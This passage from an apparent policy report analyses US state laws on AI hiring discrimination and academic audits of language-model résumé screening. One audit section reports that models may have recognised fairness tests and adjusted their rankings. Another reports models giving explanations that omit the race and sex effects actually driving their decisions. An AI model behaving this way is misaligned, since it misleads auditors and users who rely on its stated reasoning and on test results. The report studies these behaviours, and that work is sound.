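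These limits create some bad incentives. A developer whose policy permits résumé screening with human review has documented that use and arguably contracted for it, so it is more exposed to liability than a developer that bans screening but never checks whether customers comply. A developer that asks customers what they are building also takes on more risk than one that does not ask. Developers will probably respond by tightening the wording of their usage policies, while recruiters continue to use the models to screen résumés.

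The employer in the résumé example would not become a developer by writing a prompt, because the Act exempts companies that build a system only for internal use. But a vendor that wrote the same prompt and sold it as part of a hiring product would be a developer.

### Who pays in Colorado

Under the new Act, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in a lawsuit under the state's discrimination laws. It is unclear how much this adds to existing law. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says the Act creates no new private right of action. Colorado's existing employment discrimination statute applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions, and to anyone who aids and abets them.

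An applicant could argue that the legislature would not have mentioned developers if they could never be liable. A developer could answer that the section only divides liability that another law already imposes, for instance on a vendor that aided and abetted an employer. The developer's reading seems slightly better because it gives effect to both provisions, but under it the applicant would still have to prove what the developer knew.

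If both companies are liable, the court must divide the fault between them. Suppose a Colorado court awards $200,000 to applicants whom an employer rejected using a vendor's ranking tool, and finds the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. The employer's share is $120,000 and the vendor's is $80,000. The Act doesn't make either company responsible for the other's share, so if the vendor is bankrupt, the applicants may lose the $80,000 unless another Colorado rule lets them collect it from the employer. If the employer had used a general-purpose model whose developer prohibited screening, the developer's share would be zero.

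The Act also voids contract clauses that protect a company from the cost of its own discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. If OpenAI had marketed its model for hiring, it could not use the indemnity clause in its May 2025 business agreement to pass on damages for its own part in discriminatory hiring in Colorado. But the ban exempts a developer that made the required disclosures and did not intend the use, market the model for it or contract for it. The ban therefore does not void such a clause in the résumé example, where a small employer most needs protection from it.

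### California

California's regulations on automated-decision systems in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. National Law Review explains that they clarify that using a system that discriminates violates the state's existing employment discrimination law. The regulations cover systems that help people make decisions as well as those that decide alone, so they still apply when a recruiter approves the system's ranking of applicants.

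The broad definition of "agent" matters most to vendors and developers because it expressly includes companies that use an automated system to carry out a traditional employer function. Applicants can sue these companies directly because an agent counts as an employer.

California's AI employment regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the tests, their results and how the employer responded. An employer that never tested breaks no separate rule, but the applicant's lawyer can point out the lack of testing to the jury. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, write that the regulations "require anti-bias testing", which is not quite accurate.

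Testing isn't an automatic defence either. If the employer in the résumé example had found the ratio of 0.70 and switched to the better prompt, the test would help its defence, but if it had kept using the original prompt, the test would probably be the applicant's best evidence. California therefore gives employers a reason to look for disparities, while the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion gives them reasons not to.

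Employers must also keep records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). An expert could use those records to reconstruct the employer's selection rates, and perhaps to rerun the old prompt if the developer still offers the model.

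### Illinois

Illinois's HB 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. It forbids employers to use AI in recruiting, hiring, promotion or dismissal if the AI "has the effect of" discriminating against people in a protected class. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes.

Courts will probably read a business necessity defence into the provision, since disparate impact law normally allows one. The provision itself contains no such defence, so a literal reading might seem to prohibit even a well-validated ranking with a ratio of 0.70.

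HB 3773 also forbids employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. An employer that pastes whole résumés into a general-purpose model cannot easily tell whether the applicants' addresses affected their scores. The simplest precaution is to delete the addresses before giving the résumés to the model.

### New Jersey

New Jersey's rules come closest to a full state version of the federal doctrine and are stricter in some ways. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) prohibit practices with an unjustified disparate impact, even if no one meant to discriminate. They apply to employment, housing, lending, contracting and businesses open to the public. Applicants can complain to the Division or go directly to court.

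An employer that relies on an outside product must take "reasonable steps" to make sure it complies. The rules do not list those steps or guarantee that an employer who takes them will win a case. For a general-purpose model, reasonable steps might include reading the developer's documentation and running the prompt on old résumés. Under the rules, a tool may also have a disparate impact if nobody has adequately tested it before use. One example they give is facial analysis software that its makers tested mostly on white people without disabilities.

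In New Jersey, a less discriminatory alternative proposed by the applicant doesn't have to work equally well. Responding to objections from two groups, the state's Division on Civil Rights explained that an alternative can count even if it is somewhat less efficient or more costly, and it removed the words "equally effective" from its draft. The Justice Department's opinion adds almost the same words to the federal test. In the résumé example, a new prompt that predicted job performance slightly less well but cut the gap between groups by more than half might be a valid alternative in New Jersey, but it would almost certainly fail under the Justice Department's approach.

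A landlord has a harder task than an employer. Once a tenant shows a disparate impact, the landlord has to prove both that its practice is necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. It can do this by identifying the options it considered and explaining its choice, which would be hard if it had tried only one prompt.

The Division prefers individualised assessments to blanket exclusions (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD*, 2025). It is unclear whether this preference helps landlords or tenants when a language model screens applications. A landlord could argue that the model reads every application in full, but a tenant could answer that the landlord applied the same unexamined criteria to everyone.

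New Jersey has also made the federal Uniform Guidelines part of its own rules and extended them to every characteristic that state law protects, including age and disability. If the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, New Jersey employers will apparently still have to follow the 1978 version, with its four-fifths rule and validation standards.

A plaintiff can also challenge a policy that will "predictably" have a disparate impact as soon as the company approves or announces it. She needs empirical evidence, which might have to come from tests of the same model elsewhere if the company hasn't yet made any decisions under the policy.

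### Texas and Connecticut

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, takes the opposite approach to New Jersey's. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A rejected job applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim against the employer under Texas's older employment law.

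The Texas law fills one gap in Title VII. It would let the attorney general sue a company that published a model it had secretly trained to mark down graduates of historically Black colleges. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. Few cases will involve such intent. When an ordinary model favours one group, it does so without anyone intending it, because of patterns in its training data.

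Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5, now Public Act 26-15, on May 27, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Proskauer calls it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, but its official title is *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Since October 1, the law has provided that the use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a complaint that an employer discriminated. Colorado's new Act has a similar rule.

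This probably changes little, since an employer was already responsible for the selection methods it used. But it should quickly defeat the argument that the software, not the employer, rejected the applicant. It does not settle whether disparate impact alone is enough for liability. Connecticut's courts usually look to federal law in employment discrimination cases, so if the Supreme Court narrowed Title VII, applicants in Connecticut might lose protection too. Applicants in New Jersey have more protection because the state's rules spell out the disparate impact test.

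Connecticut borrowed much of California's language on anti-bias testing, including "quality, efficacy, recency and scope". It left out California's reference to a lack of testing, but an applicant can still raise that point.

From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants in writing, before the decision, that they use such a tool, what it is called, and what personal data it will analyse. The developer must supply the information the employer needs for this notice, but only if someone advertised, configured, sold or licensed the tool for employment decisions. A developer can agree by contract to take over the employer's notice duties.

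The same Connecticut statute expressly regulates developers of the largest general-purpose models. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature evidently knew how to regulate these companies directly, but it imposed no similar duty on them for discrimination.

### New York City's bias audit

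Of the jurisdictions covered here, only New York City requires a numerical test. Under Local Law 144, an employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool will be used. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

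The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out how auditors calculate the impact ratio. If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. If it scores people, the auditor finds the median score for everyone, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each group's share by the highest group's share. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

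The median can hide a gap that appears at the employer's real cut-off. In the résumé example, suppose 324 of the 600 applicants in group A scored above the median, along with 176 of the 400 in group B:

(176 / 400) / (324 / 600) = 0.44 / 0.54 ≈ 0.81

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.81, just above four-fifths. But it interviewed only the top 264 people, and at that cut-off the ratio was 0.70.

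Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.30 could comply. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested the age claim against Workday. An applicant can use the audit mainly as evidence for a claim under another law, so employers have a reason to decide that the audit requirement doesn't apply to them.

They have considerable room to do so. The requirement applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. The employer in the résumé example would be covered because it relied only on the scores. An employer that told its recruiters to treat the scores as one factor among several might not be covered, even if the recruiters nearly always followed the ranking.

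For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider could not tell from the other employers' silence whether they were breaking the law, used no such tool, or used one in a way they considered exempt.

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit covering the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

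The audit requirement also suits vendors' products better than general-purpose models. When many employers use the same hiring tool, an auditor can combine their data under certain conditions. An employer that writes its own prompt has no other employers' data to combine with its own, so it must pay for its own audit, and changing the prompt could make the published ratio meaningless.

### Which laws bind the developer?

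None of these laws requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for disparate impact. Texas's law applies to the developer regardless of the model's intended use, but prohibits only intentional discrimination. Colorado and Connecticut require the developer only to pass on information, and only if the model is sufficiently linked to the decisions their laws cover, for example because it was sold or licensed for that purpose. A developer that sells its own screening tool would have to comply with both states' laws.

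Illinois's new provision names only employers, and Local Law 144 names only employers and employment agencies. Neither puts a duty on an ordinary software vendor or on the company that trained the model inside the vendor's tool. Vendors may supply audits to win customers, but the employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

California's regulations could apply to a developer that has never marketed its model for hiring, because their definition of an agent depends on what a company does for the employer. But Workday, the subject of Judge Lin's June 2026 ruling, is much easier to classify as an agent than a developer that processes a recruiter's prompt without knowing the prompt's purpose.

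New Jersey's rules mostly concern deployers, but housing may be an exception. The state's discrimination law applies to "any person" in the housing market, and the state's Division on Civil Rights confirmed that its rules do not narrow that scope. So if a developer's AI agent rejected a tenant, she could sue the developer without first proving that the developer was the landlord's legal agent. She would still have to show that the developer, and not just the landlord, denied her the home.

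New Jersey bill *S4279* would explicitly cover model developers. As introduced, it would prohibit a covered entity, or its agent, vendor or "model developer", from using an automated decision system in a way that results in a disparate impact. Because the prohibition applies to "use", a developer could argue that it only supplied the model and that the employer used it.

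## What do fairness tests of general-purpose models show?

American law does not require developers to run fairness tests on their models, but academic researchers have run many. In most of these tests, a model screens job applicants whose apparent race or sex the researchers control. In recent tests, models have usually treated Black and White applicants about equally or slightly favoured Black applicants, and they have favoured women more often than men. But the results depend heavily on the prompt and on whether the model is choosing people to interview or estimating their pay. They are also weak evidence of disparate impact, which depends on who actually applies for a job.

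### Changing only the name

The usual test is adapted from one that economists designed for human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now give language models pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name or another signal, such as a pronoun. If the model's output consistently favors one version, the signal must be the reason.

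In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they invented four pairs of applicants, with a distinctively Black name for one applicant in each pair and a distinctively White name for the other. They gave each model one applicant at a time and had it answer only yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, advanced White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. The whole gap comes from the 1,396 pairs in which only one applicant advanced. The White applicant advanced in 953 of them and the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510. If names had no effect, chance would typically produce a difference of about √1,396, or 37.

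None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White applicants. Seven clearly favoured Black applicants, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points, and two more favoured them by margins that could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, but 10 of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

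Under the four-fifths rule, a gap of a few percentage points matters more when few people pass. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 25% of applicants and favoured women by 5.8 points, or roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's is 0.79, so the rule would flag it. GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced 91% of applicants, so its racial gap gives a ratio of 0.98.

A model can also show no gap between groups even when names affect its decisions about individual applicants. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total, but it favoured the White and Black applicants almost equally often. Some of the differences may be random, since a model can answer the same request differently even at settings meant to prevent this. But if an applicant did lose a phone screen because of her name, it does not help her that another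 applicant gained one for the same reason.

### Adding realistic details

A test that gives the model only a résumé and a short instruction may miss a gap that appears in actual use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps close to zero with simple hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

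Every clear gap favoured Black applicants over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but the gap was about as large after they deleted that language.

The gap disappeared when the three commercial models were asked to explain their reasoning before answering. It came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody in this test, so an older version had to be used instead. Many employers interview only a small share of applicants, so the prompt with the 10% limit may be closer to normal use than the simple prompt.

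The explanations for the decisions never mentioned race or sex, even in a scenario where Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. A recruiter reviewing these decisions one by one would probably have found nothing wrong.

Deleting names does not solve the problem either. Models also favoured applicants who listed an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over applicants who listed one at Georgetown or Emory. The tool in Judge Lin's hypothetical did the reverse. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites another study in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed applicants' identities to nine models.

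Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *v*. By comparing these lists for applicants from two groups, the researchers found the direction *u* in which the groups differ, and the midpoint *b* between them. They then replaced *v* with

*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

This moves every applicant to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The four models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

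The prompts were simpler than those in a real hiring process, and most left out a detailed job description. The gaps might be smaller if the models had more relevant information to judge applicants on.

### An audit that finds no gap

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a large audit of newer models, found no clear differences between groups. The audit sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. The requests concerned job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose names signalled race and sex. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people at a time.

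None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, and a gap above 0.5 points was unlikely given the data.

An audit can also find no bias because it is too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this by adding artificial gaps to some of the rankings, and their method reliably detected the larger gaps but not the smallest. After they collected extra data on hiring, they could rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. For loans and emergency patients, they could rule out only much larger penalties, so the audit is most reassuring about hiring. It also used only 12 basic applications in each field.

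Candidates gained 0.11 places on average by being listed first, about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If the recruiter in the résumé example pastes applications in alphabetical order, a group whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet could be ranked lower. Shuffling the list is an obvious less discriminatory alternative and costs nothing.

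The audit also raises doubts about rankings of identical applications. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When Vohra and Ravikiran later asked the models the purpose of such a request, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models may have recognised the test and adjusted their rankings, but they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. A tie between otherwise identical applications therefore reveals very little. When the applications varied in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test.

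### Can the models pick the better applicant?

A model that ignores names could still be bad at choosing employees. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues wrote pairs of résumés for 186 real job descriptions. In some pairs, one applicant had all the other's qualifications plus one, two or three more from the job description. In others, the applicants were equally qualified but differed in apparent race or sex.

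| Model | Chose the better applicant, one extra qualification | Three extra qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges cover two sets of résumés, each written by a different model. In most errors, the model failed to choose an applicant rather than choosing the weaker one. On anonymised real résumés from Reddit, the nine models' success rate was 9 points lower on average.

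When the models had to choose between equally qualified applicants, they generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups. For a sales job that required German, the gaps shrank or reversed. Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers have overcorrected for earlier bias against minorities and women.

An employer might cite results like these to defend its ranking as job-related. They would help a little, because they suggest that the better models follow the qualifications in the job description. But they don't show that applicants with high scores do the job better, as a criterion-related validation study would need to. Choosing between two customer-service applicants with different strengths is also harder than spotting the one with an extra qualification.

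### Why the audits disagree

The same model can favour different groups in different tasks. In the phone-screen test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o mini advanced women 1.85 points more often than men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model estimated salaries $899 higher on average for men than for women with the same work history, education and skills. An employer that used it for both tasks might interview more women but offer them lower salaries.

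Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five older models estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

However, the versions also described the candidates differently, using words such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. When both versions had the same descriptions, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the descriptions. These differences make the test less useful for isolating the effect of gender, but perhaps more realistic, since men and women may describe themselves differently.

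The wording of a job advertisement can also affect applicants' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with public weights and found that assertive wording lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-White applicants' scores. But the main cause of the lower scores was the researchers' explicit labels for applicants' race and sex, which real résumés seldom contain.

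Results also depend on the baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to copies without names. For one underqualified applicant, a Gemini model scored the Black, Hispanic and White versions lower than the nameless one. An audit that compared only the three named versions would miss this penalty.

| Audit | Task | Scale | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screen | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each for race | White applicants and men with GPT-3.5 Turbo; Black applicants and women, or neither, with most newer models |
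| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no to an interview, with company details | Commercial and open models | Black applicants and women, by up to 12 points |
| Castleman and colleagues | Choice between two résumés | Nine models, 186 job descriptions | Usually anyone but White men; about even with GPT-5 |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Five older models, 2,484 résumés in 12 versions | Men, by up to 2.8% |
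| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings, decisions and rankings | Five newer models, 40,726 requests | No clear difference |

Earlier audits also had conflicting results. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to make many kinds of decisions about people, including in hiring and credit. The model tended to favour women and minorities, and a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the gap. Two years later, Karvonen and Marks used the same kind of instruction and found that it failed when the prompt was more realistic.

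Gaebler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started with 1,373 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They gave a model each applicant's résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers, and asked it to rate the applicant from 1 to 5. This was much closer to real hiring than rating a résumé alone. The differences in ratings were moderate and again favoured women and minorities.

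Also in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found the opposite with three embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into numbers and measure how similar they are. The models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of comparisons. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed the data for one of the models and found that the lowest group's selection rate was on average 0.763 of the highest group's.

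After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to teach it how to behave. Gao and colleagues think this further training first pushed models towards favouring minorities and has since made them more neutral. That fits how OpenAI's models changed over time in their audit. It could also explain the result for embedding models, which mainly measure similarity and may have had less of this training. But none of these audits compared the same model before and after the training, so the explanation is still a guess.

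### What a changed name cannot show

A paired test checks whether a model treats two equally qualified people differently because of a protected trait. This is close to the question in a disparate treatment case, except that the employer may not know about the effect and so may not intend it. White and male applicants could also complain, since Title VII protects them too.

A model can pass a paired test and still have a disparate impact. Suppose the employer in the résumé example changes the names on all 1,000 résumés and every score stays the same. The model has passed the test, but 30% of group A and 21% of group B still get interviews. The model may give higher scores for an unbroken work history, which fewer people in group B have. A paired test cannot detect this because it gives both applicants the same history.

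A model can also favour a group's names and still have a disparate impact on that group. If group B's selection rate would have been 18% without names, and the names add three percentage points, its rate is the same 21%. An audit would find a bias in favour of group B, even though the group's rejected applicants would have good statistical evidence of a disparity against them.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure both kinds of effect. They used population statistics to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so education, experience, names and home states vary between groups roughly as they do in reality. Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100, and the researchers divided the gap between groups into three parts:

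total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here mean education and experience, and proxies mean names and addresses. If a model gives men 3 extra points for experience but takes away 3 points through the direct effect of gender, the total gap is zero, and comparing average scores won't reveal either effect. Yu and colleagues examined 120 cases. Effects cancelled out this way in 6 of them, and both qualifications and proxies affected the scores in 53.

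The researchers also found a direct effect in 49 of 80 cases in which the résumé did not state the applicant's race or sex. This is odd, because the model could infer those traits only from the rest of the résumé. Some of the direct effect may be an effect of names, since the researchers had to combine rare categories in their calculations.

An employer cannot rely on a researcher's decision to treat education as a permitted factor. Yu and colleagues call the effect of education and experience the "business necessity" path, but Duke Power's diploma rule was also an education requirement, and the Supreme Court rejected it in *Griggs*.

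### Do upstream tests predict decisions?

A developer runs upstream tests on a model before knowing how customers will use it. Downstream tests examine the model inside a particular deployer's process. If upstream results predicted downstream ones, a developer could test a model once for all its deployers.

The evidence so far is discouraging, because models that show little bias in one test can show much more in another. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues in which models showed negligible bias when answering benchmark questions but pronounced bias when giving advice on salary negotiations. A 2025 study by Bai and colleagues found that models that passed direct tests for prejudice still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates. Similarly, in Karvonen and Marks's results, adding a few lines about the company widened a gap from 2 points to 11.

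Zollo and colleagues show how a reasonable metric can lead an employer to choose the wrong model. They created 250 résumés for a social worker's job and made four versions of each, with a White, Black, Asian or Hispanic name, for a total of 1,000 applications. Five small models summarised every application for a hiring manager. The upstream test used ROUGE, a standard measure of how closely a summary's wording matches that of a reference summary. Each model's scores for the four groups differed by at most 0.02. Llama 2 7B had the highest average, so an employer would probably have chosen it and considered it fair.

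The researchers then had a larger model act as the hiring manager. It scored each summary from 1 to 10, and applicants whose summaries scored at least 9 got an interview.

| Llama 2 7B's summaries | Largest gap in interview rates | Applicants out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the applicant's name | 5.2 points | 13 |
| Written without it, with the name added afterwards | 2.0 points | 5 |

When the names were hidden from the summariser, the best-off group got 96 interviews and the worst-off got 91, a gap of 5 instead of 13. The simulated manager saw the names in both versions, so differences in the summaries seem to account for about 8 of the 13 lost interviews. Gemma 2 2B had a slightly lower ROUGE score, but its summaries produced a gap of less than 2 points.

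ROUGE can miss differences between summaries. Another of the five models summarized the same résumé under two names. It wrote 1,009 characters for "John Harris" and described him as compassionate, but wrote 733 characters for "Diego Hernandez" and left that word out. Hernandez's summary had the better ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, but only Harris got an interview.

The numbers are weaker evidence that Llama 2 7B discriminates. If the 250 applicants in each group were different people, a gap of 5.2 points would be only about 1.2 standard errors. Because every group had the same résumés, a paired comparison is more sensitive, but even then a net difference of 13 is statistically significant only if the decision changed with the name on fewer than about 42 résumés. The experiment used settings that add randomness, so decisions could easily have differed on more résumés than that. The 5.2-point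 gap is also the largest of several possible gaps. Zollo and colleagues present the case as an illustration rather than a realistic simulation of hiring, and it works well as an illustration.

Other experiments by Zollo and colleagues show how easily a test's conditions can change its result. For red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, they had seven models each write 1,000 hostile questions about women, then put the questions to four chatbots. Llama 3 8B gave the most toxic answers overall, but a company that used only the questions written by Mistral 7B would have concluded that Llama 3 8B was the least biased of the four.

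The earlier part of a conversation can also affect test results. Gemma 2 2B looked more prejudiced than the larger Gemma 2 9B when a hostile question came on its own, but less so after several exchanges about school mathematics or health. Another experiment changed only the setting that controls how much freedom an image generator has. Pictures of women from four ethnic groups were about equally sexualised at one end of the range, but at the other end pictures of Latina women were far more sexualised than the rest. None of these experiments involved decisions about jobs or homes, but a developer that tests one model at one setting for those uses would face the same problem.

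### People who follow the model's advice

Developers' usage policies rely heavily on human review to prevent harm, which assumes that reviewers will correct biased recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this assumption. Without AI, people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When advised by an AI system that favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

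That figure is the most extreme result, not an average. At that level, if people made 100 choices between equally qualified candidates from groups A and B, group A would get 90 jobs and group B 10, even though a person made every decision. Having recruiters approve the results gives an employer little protection if they behave like this. Under Chang's test, such behavior would also make it easier to treat the software's vendor as the employer's agent.

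The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since people in a study have less at stake than a manager who will work with the new employee. But a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 1,000 résumés probably has less time for each decision than the participants did.

### One model, many employers

When many employers use the same model, they may all reject the same applicants. Suppose ten employers each interview 30% of group A and 21% of group B. If they decide independently, few applicants are rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and prompt for similar jobs, and the model gives each applicant the same score every time, an applicant rejected by one employer is rejected by all ten.

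| Chance that all ten reject an applicant | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.8% | 70% |
| Group B | 9.5% | 79% |

Each employer's selection rates are the same in both columns, with a ratio of 0.70. Auditors who examined one employer at a time therefore could not detect the difference between the columns, although it matters a great deal to the applicants.

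Actual models fall somewhere between the two columns. Castleman and colleagues looked for "high consensus" errors, which more than half of their nine models made on the same pair of résumés. The proportion was 13% when the applicants differed in educational credentials and 12% when they differed in soft skills such as curiosity. So different models do not usually make the same mistakes, and applicants get some protection when employers use competing models.

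Employers that share one model should agree more often than that, but their prompts, jobs and cut-offs differ. Even the order of the résumés can change a ranking, and this randomness gives rejected applicants another chance elsewhere. Researchers would need to follow individual applicants across several employers to find out how often one model causes the same people to be rejected repeatedly. Derek Mobley's hundred rejections would fit such a pattern, but they could have other causes.

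### What each company can measure

| Question | Developer | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a name change the model's answer? | Yes, across many jobs and prompts | Yes, in its own tool | Yes, with its own prompt |
| Does the model represent race or sex internally? | Yes | Only if it has the weights | Only if it has the weights |
| Do real applicants from different groups pass at different rates? | Rarely | Often, if customers share data on race and sex | Yes, if applicants disclose their race and sex |
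| Do people with high scores do the job better? | No | Only if customers share performance data | Yes, with enough hires |

The developer has the best tools for studying the model itself. It can run thousands of paired tests, compare a new version with the old one before release, and try the internal correction that Karvonen and Marks propose. It can also retrain the model, which the search method of Hays and colleagues requires. Its tests would be more useful if they varied the company details, the job and the order of applicants instead of relying on one simple prompt. But the developer doesn't know which applicants a customer will have or how many the customer will interview.

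A vendor that serves many employers can run tests that are closer to real decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by a company that sells a matching model trained on real hiring data, compares that model with several general-purpose ones for accuracy and for bias by race and sex. Few developers have such data. But the company has an obvious interest in the outcome, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites research from 2020 that found vendors' claims about reducing bias often did not match any technically defensible definition of fairness.

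The deployer is the only one of the three that always knows the cut-off and the people it rejected. An employer with too few applicants for a meaningful comparison can still run paired tests on its own prompt, or use Castleman and colleagues' method to generate test résumés from its own job description. These tests cost little and need no information about anyone's race. But to find out whether its ranking has a disparate impact, the employer has to count how many real applicants from each group got an interview.

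## Can developers be obliged to test for discrimination downstream?

An employer can count how many interviews each group gets, but few employers will run thousands of paired tests on a model before they use it. A legislature that wants this testing done could require developers to test their models before release, give deployers what they need for their own tests, or monitor how customers use the models. Some of these duties are much harder than others because a developer sees neither the applicants nor the outcomes.

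Testing before release is the easiest option. The race audit by Gao and colleagues took 48,048 requests per model, which would cost about $240 at half a cent per request, but that covers only one prompt and one kind of decision. Repeating the audit for every combination of 20 kinds of decision, 10 prompts and 5 languages would take 1,000 audits and cost about $240,000. Even if the model had no bias, about 50 audits would show a statistically significant gap by chance at the 5% level. A large developer can afford this, but the results may not predict what happens in a particular employer's process.

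Helping deployers test is also feasible, and probably more useful. The developer could keep each version of the model available for a fixed period, warn customers before changing it, and publish a set of test résumés with instructions. It could do all this without knowing anything about the applicants. The employer in the résumé example could then check whether names affect the results of its own prompt before it ranks anybody. A company that publishes a model's weights could post the same résumés and instructions with them, and its users would never lose access to an old version.

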